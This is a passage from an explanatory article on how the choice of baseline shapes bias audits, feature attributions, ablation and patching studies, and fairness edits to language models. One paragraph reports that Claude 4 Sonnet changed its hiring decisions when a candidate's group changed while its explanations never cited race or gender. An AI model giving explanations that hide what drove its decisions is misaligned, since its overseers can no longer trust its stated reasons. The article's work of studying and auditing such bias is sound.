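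Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to determine by experiment which baseline works best. They used each baseline to rank the pixels in 1,000 pictures that a network had classified correctly, then removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's score fell. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well.

But removing a pixel means replacing it with something, so the test needs a baseline of its own. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the important area, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random rankings. Sturmfels and colleagues did not settle on a best baseline.

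Judging attribution maps by eye is also unreliable. In one experiment, researchers altered handwritten digits so that the brightness of one corner revealed the correct label. A simple edge detector produced maps that looked sensible because they outlined the digits. But the network was relying on the corner, as attributions with a training-data background correctly showed.

In a July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a result which changes with the baseline is a failure only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. Otherwise, results from different baselines answer different questions. Their example is a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because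 only the second differs from the baseline.

In their ten-item checklist for published studies, they ask for the baseline or background distribution and its number of samples, what the method does with absent features, and whether a chart shows signed or absolute values. The last question is important here. The survey credits Sturmfels and colleagues with showing that zero and mean baselines can disagree on the sign for most features, but the maps in the Sturmfels article plot absolute values, which cannot show a change of sign.

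### Features that go together with group membership

A background distribution can be marginal or conditional. Suppose the method has switched an applicant's gender to "man" and must replace his other features. A marginal background draws the replacement values from everyone in the data, while a conditional background draws them only from men. The two differ when gender is related to the other features, as it usually is.

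Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a removal company that records whether applicants are men and whether they are good at lifting. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. One model hires every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. It gives a man who lifts well a score of 1, and the average score is 0.9, so the difference to explain is 0.1.

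A marginal background attributes the whole 0.1 to gender. With a conditional background, learning that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man, which raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05. The explanation attributes only half of the result to gender, even though the model discriminates purely by gender.

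Suppose a second model hires everyone who lifts well, regardless of gender. A woman who doesn't lift well scores 0, compared with an average of 0.5.

| Model and applicant | Background | Due to gender | Due to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires men only; a man who lifts well | Marginal | +0.10 | 0 |
| Hires men only; a man who lifts well | Conditional | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Hires good lifters only; a woman who doesn't lift well | Marginal | 0 | −0.50 |
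| Hires good lifters only; a woman who doesn't lift well | Conditional | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal background on causal grounds. Observing that a feature has some value also gives information about whatever tends to go with that value, while setting the feature to that value changes only the feature. They argue that dropping a feature from a model's input is an intervention on the model, so the replacement values should not depend on the features that remain. Their argument contradicts the original justification for SHAP, although the SHAP package often used marginal values as an approximation.

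Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to conditional backgrounds. Their linear model of diabetes ignored seven of its ten features, yet a conditional background gave those seven non-zero attributions, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected feature. Conditional values are also hard to estimate, because few people in a data set share someone's exact measurements. If each of a person's values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the person, and all the features get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this.

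The argument for conditional backgrounds is that marginal ones can include combinations of features that no real person has. No women in the removal company's data lift well, but a marginal background still tests the model on such women, and a model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues add that conditional values can reveal when a model relies on a protected group through related features. The third and fourth rows of the table show both sides of this for the second model, which does not use gender but selects no women.

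*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends a marginal background for questions about the model itself and a conditional one for questions about the wider system that the model is part of. On this view, an auditor should use a marginal background to test whether the code uses gender, and a conditional one to test whether gender predicts the outcome. If the causes behind the data are known, a third kind of background can take them into account.

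### Baselines for words

Text has no obvious equivalent of zero to use as a baseline. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The integrated gradients method follows a line between two embeddings, and most points on that line don't correspond to any word. Shapley value methods avoid this by replacing whole words, but they still require a choice of replacement.

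Merrick and Taly mention the empty string as a baseline for programs that rate the sentiment of a text. The total attribution is then easy to describe as the difference between the score for the text and the score for no text. This difference provides little information about gender or race, because nearly everything in the text has changed.

A tester can study one word by replacing it and keeping the rest of the text. Padding, the filler that makes texts equally long, carries no meaning, but it may never have appeared in the middle of a sentence in the model's training data. A mask marker is more natural for models like BERT, which were trained to predict hidden words. However, if the model fills the gap in "the nurse said ___ was tired" with "she", the real word "she" will seem to add nothing and "he" will seem to add a lot. A neutral word such as "they" keeps the sentence readable, but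 it can suggest several people or a non-binary person.

When only one word or name differs from the baseline, it receives the entire difference in the model's output, because the attributions must sum to that difference and unchanged features get zero. Attribution is then the same subtraction as in the behavioural tests, so their results can be read as attributions. In Webster's test of Gemini, for example, a White woman's name had a negative attribution against "Name Redacted" and a positive one against a White man's name. Placeholders can also have effects of their own, as the letters did in Rozado's anonymous CVs.

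When the input differs from the baseline by several words, how the attribution is divided among them also depends on the method and on what counts as a feature. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, and the right unit might be part of a word, a phrase or a whole document. A name split into three pieces could have two positive attributions and one negative, so it is safer to treat the name as one feature.

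### One group as the background for another

The contrast between individuals can also become a contrast between groups. Take every member of K as an input and use the members of H as the background. The attributions for one member of K add up to that person's score minus H's average score. Averaging over all the members of K gives

Σ<sub>i</sub> (average attribution of feature *i*) = (average score of K) − (average score of H)

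so the features' attributions divide up the whole gap between the groups, as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition does. Merrick and Taly prove the step that makes this work, which is that attributions against a background equal the average of the attributions against its individual members.

For the two crossing rules, with H averaging four years of experience and K two, K scores 1.5 points below H. The attributions are −1.5 for experience and 0 for group, which matches the average of the two Oaxaca–Blinder versions. Using K as the background for H instead gives +1.5 and 0. Swapping the groups always reverses the signs but leaves the sizes unchanged, because it runs each order of switches in reverse. This is tidier than the Oaxaca–Blinder result only because averaging has already cancelled the disagreement between the two versions.

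Using everyone as the background changes each group's totals, but with only two groups it doesn't change the comparison between them. In the gender model with 80% men, men's average attribution for gender is +0.4 and women's is −1.6. The difference is −2, the same as when men alone are the background. With three or more groups, the differences in attribution between two groups still add up to the gap between them, but how that gap is divided among the features can depend on who else is in the background.

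The attribution for group membership covers only the model's direct use of it. In the removal company's data, the model that uses only lifting selects 56% of the men and none of the women. With men as a marginal background for women, the attributions add up to −0.56, which is the difference between the two rates, and all of it goes to lifting and none to gender.

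## Baselines for removing parts of a model

To find out what an internal part of a model contributes, researchers usually switch it off and measure how the output changes. Because the part always has some level of activity, switching it off means replacing that activity with another value, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether the part seems to help or harm a group.

### How ablation and patching work

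A part can be a single neuron, a whole layer or an attention head, which carries information from one word of the text to another. Each part takes in numbers from earlier parts and produces numbers of its own, its activity. To ablate a part, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the output, such as a résumé's score. The researcher then runs the same prompt again, overwrites the part's activity with a substitute value and lets the rest of the model continue as usual. The part's effect is

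effect = (output of the intact model) − (output with the substitute)

A positive effect means that the score was higher with the part's real activity than with the substitute.

Activation patching is the same procedure, except that the substitute activity comes from a second prompt. A researcher could run the model on a résumé with a woman's name, save the activity of one part, and insert it while the model reads the same résumé with a man's name. The effect of the replacement is the change in the man's score, such as a drop of 0.2 points.

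A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses one such method, which averages gradients along a straight line between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients do for inputs.

### What to use as the substitute

| Substitute | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | How much does the part's whole activity add to the output? |
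| Mean over a dataset | How much does it matter that the activity on this prompt differs from the average? |
| Activity from another prompt | What would change if the part responded as it does to that prompt? |
| Fitted constant | How much does the model lose if the part must give the same response to every prompt, and that response is the best available? |

Zero is the simplest baseline, but some parts are never at zero when the model works normally. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, warn that setting parts to zero can produce activity unlike the model's usual activity, crediting the point to Li and Janson (2024). The mean is often closer to normal, but a neuron that is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Activity from another prompt is always a value the part can take, but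 it may not fit the text around it.

Li and Janson also use fitted constants, in a method they call optimal ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that chooses the constants to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model. No other constants do less damage by that measure, so the remaining damage occurs because the removed part can no longer respond to the prompt.

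### A part that helps women and harms them

Suppose one part of a résumé-scoring model has an activity of 3 on men's résumés and 1 on women's, and each unit of activity adds 0.1 to the score. With equal numbers of résumés from men and women, the mean activity is 2.

| Substitute | Value | Effect for men | Effect for women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Women's activity | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
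| Mean | 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Men's activity | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The part raises everyone's score when measured against zero, but it raises men's scores and lowers women's when measured against the mean. The difference between the groups is 0.2 in every row because the baseline cancels out again. A fitted constant would also be 2 here if the researcher chose it to minimise the average squared error in the scores.

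Mean ablation can give effects of either sign, depending on the dataset used to compute the mean. If men wrote 90% of the résumés, the mean would be 2.8 and the effects would be +0.02 and −0.18. If the researcher averaged over ordinary web text, where the part was mostly inactive and had a mean of 0.2, the part would help both groups again. Published studies also use different datasets. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the model's training data, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) averages over prompts for a single task.

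The substitute also affects where the scores end up. Suppose men's résumés score 6.3 and women's 6.1, and this part of the model causes the whole gap. Any fixed substitute closes the gap, but zero leaves both groups at 6.0, the mean leaves both at 6.2, and men's activity leaves both at 6.3.

The constant difference of 0.2 depends on each unit of activity having the same effect for everyone. Suppose each unit adds 0.1 for men and 0.2 for women, because a later part of the model treats them differently. Men then score 6.3 and women 6.2. Replacing the activity with zero gives both groups 6.0, so the part seems to cause all of men's advantage. Replacing it with the mean gives men 6.2 and women 6.4, so removing the same part produces a bias towards women.

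### How much of a behaviour does a circuit explain?

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a small set of parts that they believe produces a particular behaviour. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues measure this with

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right word to a wrong one. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one.

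The fully ablated model is the baseline for both the circuit and the whole model. For example, the preference for the right word might be 4 in the whole model and 3 with only the circuit.

| Fully ablated model | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | −0.5/0.5 | −1.00 |

The same circuit can seem to explain most of the behaviour or to do worse than no circuit at all, depending on the substitute. In a real test, changing the substitute would usually change *m*(*C*) as well, because the substitute replaces everything outside the circuit.

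*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) raised this concern. Zhang and colleagues give recent figures for GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such tests. They compared a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand with circuits from three automated methods. In the task, the model has to finish sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name.

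| Circuit | Mean | Activity from another prompt | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Edge Pruning's score is furthest from 1 when the baseline is the mean and closest to 1 when it is activity from another prompt. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues selected the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their faithfulness with activity from another prompt.

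A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. The circuit worked out by hand scored 0.956 with the mean as the substitute, but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers. It scored 0.644 with activity from another prompt, but reproduced 40.6% of them. I think this matters for work on bias because a circuit that explains only the model's correct answers could miss the reasons for its unfair ones.

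### Does the substitute change other findings?

Gong and colleagues tested how well ablation finds backup heads in the same model. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name, and eight backup heads take over when those three are missing. The researchers ranked 141 heads by how much the output changed when they ablated each one alone. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

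The score was 0.603 with zero, 0.753 with the mean, 0.691 with activity from another prompt and 0.699 with random values that had the same mean and spread as real activity. A researcher who used zero might conclude that single ablations are nearly useless for finding backups, while one who used the mean would find them moderately useful.

Whether the rest of the model was intact mattered even more. Ablating the three main heads lowered the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them ablated, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four substitutes. A part that carries information about gender could likewise look unimportant if another part can replace it.

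Some conclusions survive a change of substitute. Li and Subramani replaced ablated parts with zero when comparing circuits for six tasks in five models. When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole layers of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. With one method of finding circuits, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with the mean. This may be partly because the result compares two ablations with the same substitute, like the difference between men and women in the invented example.

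Even a sensible substitute can do damage simply by disturbing the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares mean ablation with a random disturbance of the same size in the same place. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, ablating one block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the random disturbance reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, another classifier, ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the random disturbance, so the lost information clearly mattered there.

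### What patching between paired prompts misses

Patching misses the parts of a model that handle what the two prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give an example from a model that completes computer code. To choose the next symbol after a variable's name, the model has to look up whether the variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each test pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. The parts that copy the name to the end of the text do the same thing in both prompts, so patching them changes nothing, even though the model needs them.

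A bias test with paired résumés has the same weakness. Suppose a part has an activity of 3 on any résumé with a name and 1 when the name is redacted, and each unit of activity still adds 0.1. Patching between a man's résumé and a woman's gives an effect of zero, but patching from the redacted résumé gives +0.2 for both. The part produces a labelling effect that a tester cannot detect by comparing two named people.

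Gao and colleagues instead replaced each removed part with its mean value over the training data. In their early experiments, patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfying as explanations. Critics of mean ablation argue that it can put a model in an unnatural state and remove variation that the circuit needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should usually hurt performance, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruined performance. They concede that replacing each supposedly irrelevant part with any of its real values would be a stricter test, and that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

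Zero ablation and patching can also give different rankings of which parts matter most. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured the effect on a model's choice between two words. They then tested how much of that effect disappeared when they zeroed a set of heads, and how closely they could reproduce it by patching in the heads' average activity from the opposite condition. For one arrangement of the symbols, a set of 12 heads scored 0.655 for removing the effect and 0.759 for reproducing it. Another set of 12 scored 0.704 and 0.648, so which set ranks higher depends on the test.

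### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited models' internal activity to reduce bias in hiring. They first measured the bias by having models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral read real résumés, with names that signalled the candidate's race and gender, and decide whom to interview. The prompts included instructions not to discriminate, which kept the differences in interview rates close to zero in a simple version of the task.

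They stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. The differences then reached 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small, the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, as in most recent audits of chat models.

The bias also depended on the form of the answer. When the prompt included a description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering, but a bias returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's group changed, but none of its explanations gave race or gender as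 a reason.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used models whose internal activity anyone can read and edit. They ran each model on the invented decisions from Tamkin and colleagues and calculated the average activity in each layer for each group. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are a layer's averages for White and Black people, the difference *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> is the direction in which activity changes with race. They divided each number in this difference by its standard deviation so that highly variable neurons would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

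If *u* is one of these directions and *v* is the model's activity on some word, the product *v*·*u* gives the position of that activity along the direction. The target is the midpoint between the two groups:

*b* = ½(*r*<sub>1</sub>·*u* + *r*<sub>2</sub>·*u*)

The edit then moves the activity to that point:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The term in brackets is the distance from the midpoint. Subtracting it along *u* leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every word in every layer.

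The midpoint is zero only if the two groups lie equally far on either side of zero, and training does not guarantee this. In the invented example, the groups are at 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. If they were at 101 and 99, setting both to zero would move the activity by about 100 units to remove a difference of 2. In early tests, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activity may be the reason.

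Moving to the midpoint usually reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés that revealed race only through a college, such as Howard (historically Black) or Georgetown (mostly White). The directions came from a separate set of texts, so they seem to capture something more general than particular names.

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

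This is strong evidence that the edit makes the models treat the two groups more alike, but not that the midpoint is the fair level. Any fixed value of *b* puts both groups at the same position. Setting *b* to the White or Black average would make the models treat everyone more like the candidates in that group. The midpoint is a compromise between the two averages, and it could change if the researchers added a third group.

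### Later studies of bias inside models

An edit that covers only race and gender may leave a model's bias against disabled people in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) finds that language models favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. Alignment, the training meant to make models helpful and safe, shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and those of race and gender towards higher chances.

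A model can also treat groups equally in its decisions while its internal activity differs between them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that in a similar hiring task, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but an internal signal of expertise did. Changing that signal changed the hiring rates. The internal differences might therefore affect decisions in another setting, as company details affected them in Karvonen and Marks's study.

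Another way to test such signals is to push activity along a direction instead of fixing its position. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does this to a model making credit decisions and counts how many decisions change. The baseline is the model's own unedited activity, and the paper treats unequal results from opposite pushes as a sign of hidden bias. That comparison requires that each push could change a similar number of decisions. If a model approves 90% of applicants, a push towards approval can change at most 10% of its decisions, while a push towards rejection can change up to 90%.

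*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds that concepts of race and ethnicity are spread across many internal units, which suggests that switching off a few neurons is unlikely to remove them. This finding is compatible with the single directions that Karvonen and Marks used, because one direction can combine small contributions from many neurons.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tried to reduce bias by setting selected neurons to zero. They chose the neurons whose activity changed most between prompts such as "the old neighbor" and "the young neighbor", ignoring the direction of the change. In Llama 3.2 1B, they zeroed at most 40 neurons, and the model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests. But as they zeroed more neurons, the overall bias sometimes changed sign instead of shrinking steadily.

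The selection rule explains this better than the choice of zero. Suppose a second part of the résumé model has an activity of 1 for men and 3 for women, the reverse of the first, and each unit also adds 0.1 to the score. Each part's activity differs by 2 between the groups, so the rule ranks the parts equally. Their effects cancel out, so the model gives men and women equal scores. Zeroing only the first part gives women an advantage of 0.2, and zeroing only the second gives men the same advantage. Replacing either part's activity with its mean would have the same effect on the gap.

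## Choosing and reporting a baseline

No baseline suits every purpose, so an auditor should start by writing down the claim the audit is meant to support. The claim usually determines which two conditions to compare.

| Claim | Comparison | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats B and C differently | B minus C, on the same cases | Both groups' scores |
| Mentioning a group changes the result | Each group minus an unlabelled control | The exact wording of the control, and the score with a placebo label |
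| The model departs from a standard | The model's rate minus the target rate | Where the target comes from and why it is the right one |
| This feature caused this decision | The actual case minus an alternative case | Every feature that differs between the two cases |

Saying that "the model penalises C" also implies a standard for what C should have scored, even when the audit doesn't state one, and that standard needs an argument.

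### Name both conditions and the edit between them

Holland defines an effect as a difference between two conditions. A comparison is well defined when the auditor names both conditions and explains how to turn one into the other. For example, an auditor could report the change in the score when the first name goes from James to Emily and the pronouns change to match. Also changing a men's rugby club to a women's one would be a different edit and might have a different effect. The phrase "the effect of being a woman on the score" is not well defined because it doesn't name the two conditions or explain the edit.

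A description of the baseline is detailed enough if a second auditor could recreate both versions from it. "With gender removed" is too vague, because one auditor might delete the name, another might write "Name Redacted" and a third might write "Candidate A". Rozado's experiment showed that models can respond to the letter in a label like "Candidate A".

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the earlier distinction between words and people to medical audits. Swapping one description of a patient for another does not show what would have happened to a real patient of a different race, whose medical history might also have been different.

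Both conditions must also use the same cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to rate job applications from 1 to 5, then repeated part of the test with reworded instructions. In that part, the Black names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the comparison group. The raw difference for Black names under the new wording was −0.32 points, which looked like a reversal of the small advantage found earlier, but on the same applications the new wording changed the racial gap by only −0.01.

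### Choosing a reference group

Researchers often seem to pick a reference group out of habit. In most of the journal tables that Johfre and Freese surveyed, the reference group was White people or men, and the tables often didn't label it. They suspect habit partly because researchers with a theoretical reason for their choice would presumably have stated it.

One of their objections is that this habit makes the dominant group look normal and everyone else look like a deviation. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased stereotyping, because it treats boys as the standard. The experiment tested ordinary sentences, so it is only indirect evidence about regression tables.

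Their other objection is practical and harder to dispute. When a table uses White men as the reference, readers can often take White men's average straight from the intercept. To find the average for Black women, they have to add several coefficients, and the table usually gives no standard error for the sum. This makes results hardest to obtain for the people inequality research often focuses on.

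Johfre and Freese offer five guidelines and advise researchers to use the first one that applies:

1. If theory makes one category the starting point, as with the control group in an experiment, use that category.
2. If every other category is a change to or from one category, use that one. People who are divorced, widowed or never married all differ from married people in this way.
3. If the categories measure an amount, use the lowest, such as the youngest age group.
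4. If one category is defined as not being the other, use the negative one, such as "not married".
5. Otherwise, choose the group that makes the coefficients positive, because positive numbers are easier to read.

The first guideline supports using an unlabelled control to measure the effect of mentioning a group. The third guideline would make low-income students the reference group in the counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues. In graduation planning, "a student" would then be at +0.59 and affluent students at +0.98.

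Johfre and Freese recommend the fifth guideline for race and sex, the two features that bias audits examine most often. It works poorly in these audits because it makes the lowest-scoring group the zero point, so every other group seems to get a bonus and no group can show a penalty. With the résumé scores, C would be the reference, A would be at +0.3 and B at +0.6. New York City's hiring rule has the opposite problem because it uses the most successful group as the baseline, so no group can show a bonus.

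Under the guideline, chance can also determine the baseline. Suppose a model treats three groups identically and each group's average has an independent standard error of 0.05. The lowest average will typically be about 0.06 below the mean of the other two by chance, and the table will show small bonuses for those two groups.

The lowest group can also differ between models, so using it as the reference would give each model's table a different zero. To avoid this, Johfre and Freese suggest keeping one reference throughout, chosen either from the first or most important analysis or to make as many coefficients positive as possible. For an audit, it is safer to choose the reference to fit the claim. If the claim is symmetric across groups, the auditor can report every pairwise contrast and doesn't need a reference group.

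### Report the levels and test the signs

An audit should publish the average result for every condition, including the control, because a table of differences doesn't show how the control was treated. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) described the same patients as Black, White or members of two other racial groups, and as men or women, then compared each identity with a White man. In their larger study, of 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. That variation matters far more to a patient in pain than any difference between groups that the study detected.

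The pairwise contrasts come after the levels. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contrasts among *n* groups, so three groups have 3 and the fourteen identities in the counselling study have 91. Readers can calculate most of these themselves from the marginal means and quasi-variances described earlier.

The auditor should then repeat the analysis with every baseline a reasonable critic might defend and report which results keep the same sign. If a group is above zero with some baselines and below it with others, the auditor should say so and name those baselines. The auditor should exclude baselines nobody would defend, such as 10 out of 10, which would make every group look penalised. The same check applies to Oaxaca–Blinder decompositions and feature attributions. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the decompositions with each group as the reference, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes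 stating the baseline used for attributions.

When several contrasts share a reference, agreement in sign can look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a test compares seven identities with an eighth, the reference. Suppose also that the model treats all eight alike and that their average scores have independent errors with the same distribution. All seven contrasts will have the same sign whenever the reference scores highest or lowest, which has a probability of 2/8, or 25%. Seven independent contrasts would all have the same sign only 1.6% of the time.

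### Fix the baseline before seeing the results

Someone who has already seen the résumé scores can make C look favoured or penalised by choosing the baseline. Writing down the main comparison before collecting data removes that option.

Vohra and Ravikiran audited five models that judged applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and White job applicants also reversed between rating and ranking. They found no sign that it did, and none of their 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction.

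The main test was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as the one in the earlier study. The researchers therefore collected more rankings of job applicants, after declaring that they aimed to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places, the largest in the earlier study. The new data ruled out any penalty above 0.052 places. For loans and emergency care, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places. The researchers reported the extra data separately from the original test, which is a sensible way to handle a change of plan.

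Young and Matthews did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory. This is less of a concern for a study that found almost nothing than for one that found a large bias, because choosing an analysis after seeing the data usually makes it easier to find an effect. Their smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so they report that they detected no difference without claiming that none exists.

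### Measure what happens when nothing relevant changes

A method can report a bias even when the two conditions it compares do not differ in any way that matters. The size of this false result is the noise floor, and an auditor can measure it by running the method on such a pair. Two studies from October 2026 show how to do this.

*PowerBench* gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The user came from one country, and the person or group affected came from another. *PowerBench* swapped the two countries and counted the requests for which a model switched between helping and refusing. In the main test, one country was the United States or an ally and the other was China or an ally. For calibration, *PowerBench* also used pairs of neutral countries, such as Uruguay and Thailand. A country counted as neutral if it was about equally close to the United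 States and China, according to a score based on UN votes, security ties, trade and conflicts.

Average refusal rates differed between the two sides by at most 1.7 percentage points in the main test and 0.5 in the neutral one. Models that lean in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so the researchers also took the absolute value of each model's (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), the measure described earlier. They then subtracted the value expected by chance, because random changes alone usually produce an absolute value above zero. For example, if four answers change and each is equally likely to go either way, the expected absolute value is 0.375.

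For requests that would shift power, the result was 0.14 above chance in the main test (95% interval 0.09 to 0.19) and −0.004 in the neutral test (−0.04 to 0.04). The method therefore gives about zero when the sides are arbitrary. This doesn't show that models treat neutral countries alike. The pairs vary from request to request, so a preference for one neutral country over another, such as Uruguay over Thailand, would mostly cancel out.

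The neutral pairs also can't show the effect of naming nationalities at all, because both versions name two countries. When someone asked for help taking power from another party, the average refusal rate rose from 23.6% without nationalities to 31.6% with them. Part of that rise may come from the extra block of text that gave the user's country.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured a noise floor for comparisons between languages. Ten models scored stereotyped and unstereotyped versions of 362 English test items and their translations into seven other languages. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and the English average was 0.536. The average was lower in every other language, by 0.007 (Spanish) to 0.030 (Hindi).

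To find out how much of the Spanish and Hindi drops came from wording alone, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, which typically moved the average by 0.008. The Spanish drop is no larger than that, while the Hindi drop is almost four times as large.

The noise floor depends on the rewording too. It was 0.002 for German, which often returned the original text, and 0.010 for Japanese. Kumar also added artificial shifts to check what the test could detect. The test found a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%, so there could still be a difference when a result isn't significant.

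A drop in the average score does not establish that a model is less biased, even when the drop is well above the noise floor, because item scores above and below 0.5 can cancel out. For example, two items with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same average as two items with scores of 0.5. In most languages, scores for individual items were about as far from 0.5 as in English, but they followed a different pattern.

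### When a small difference hides a bias

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the person's group changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same, by running a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about advising caution with controlled drugs. A flip rate of 9% in an audit of this agent would therefore be weak evidence of bias.

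It would also be weak evidence of fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = ½(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>) + *δ*²

where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which the model disagrees with itself in the two conditions, and *δ* is the difference in the probability of a "yes". Because *δ* is squared, even a large bias barely changes the total. If a model approves 50% of one group and 60% of the other, it disagrees with itself 50% and 48% of the time. The expected flip rate is 50%, only one percentage point above the average of those two figures.

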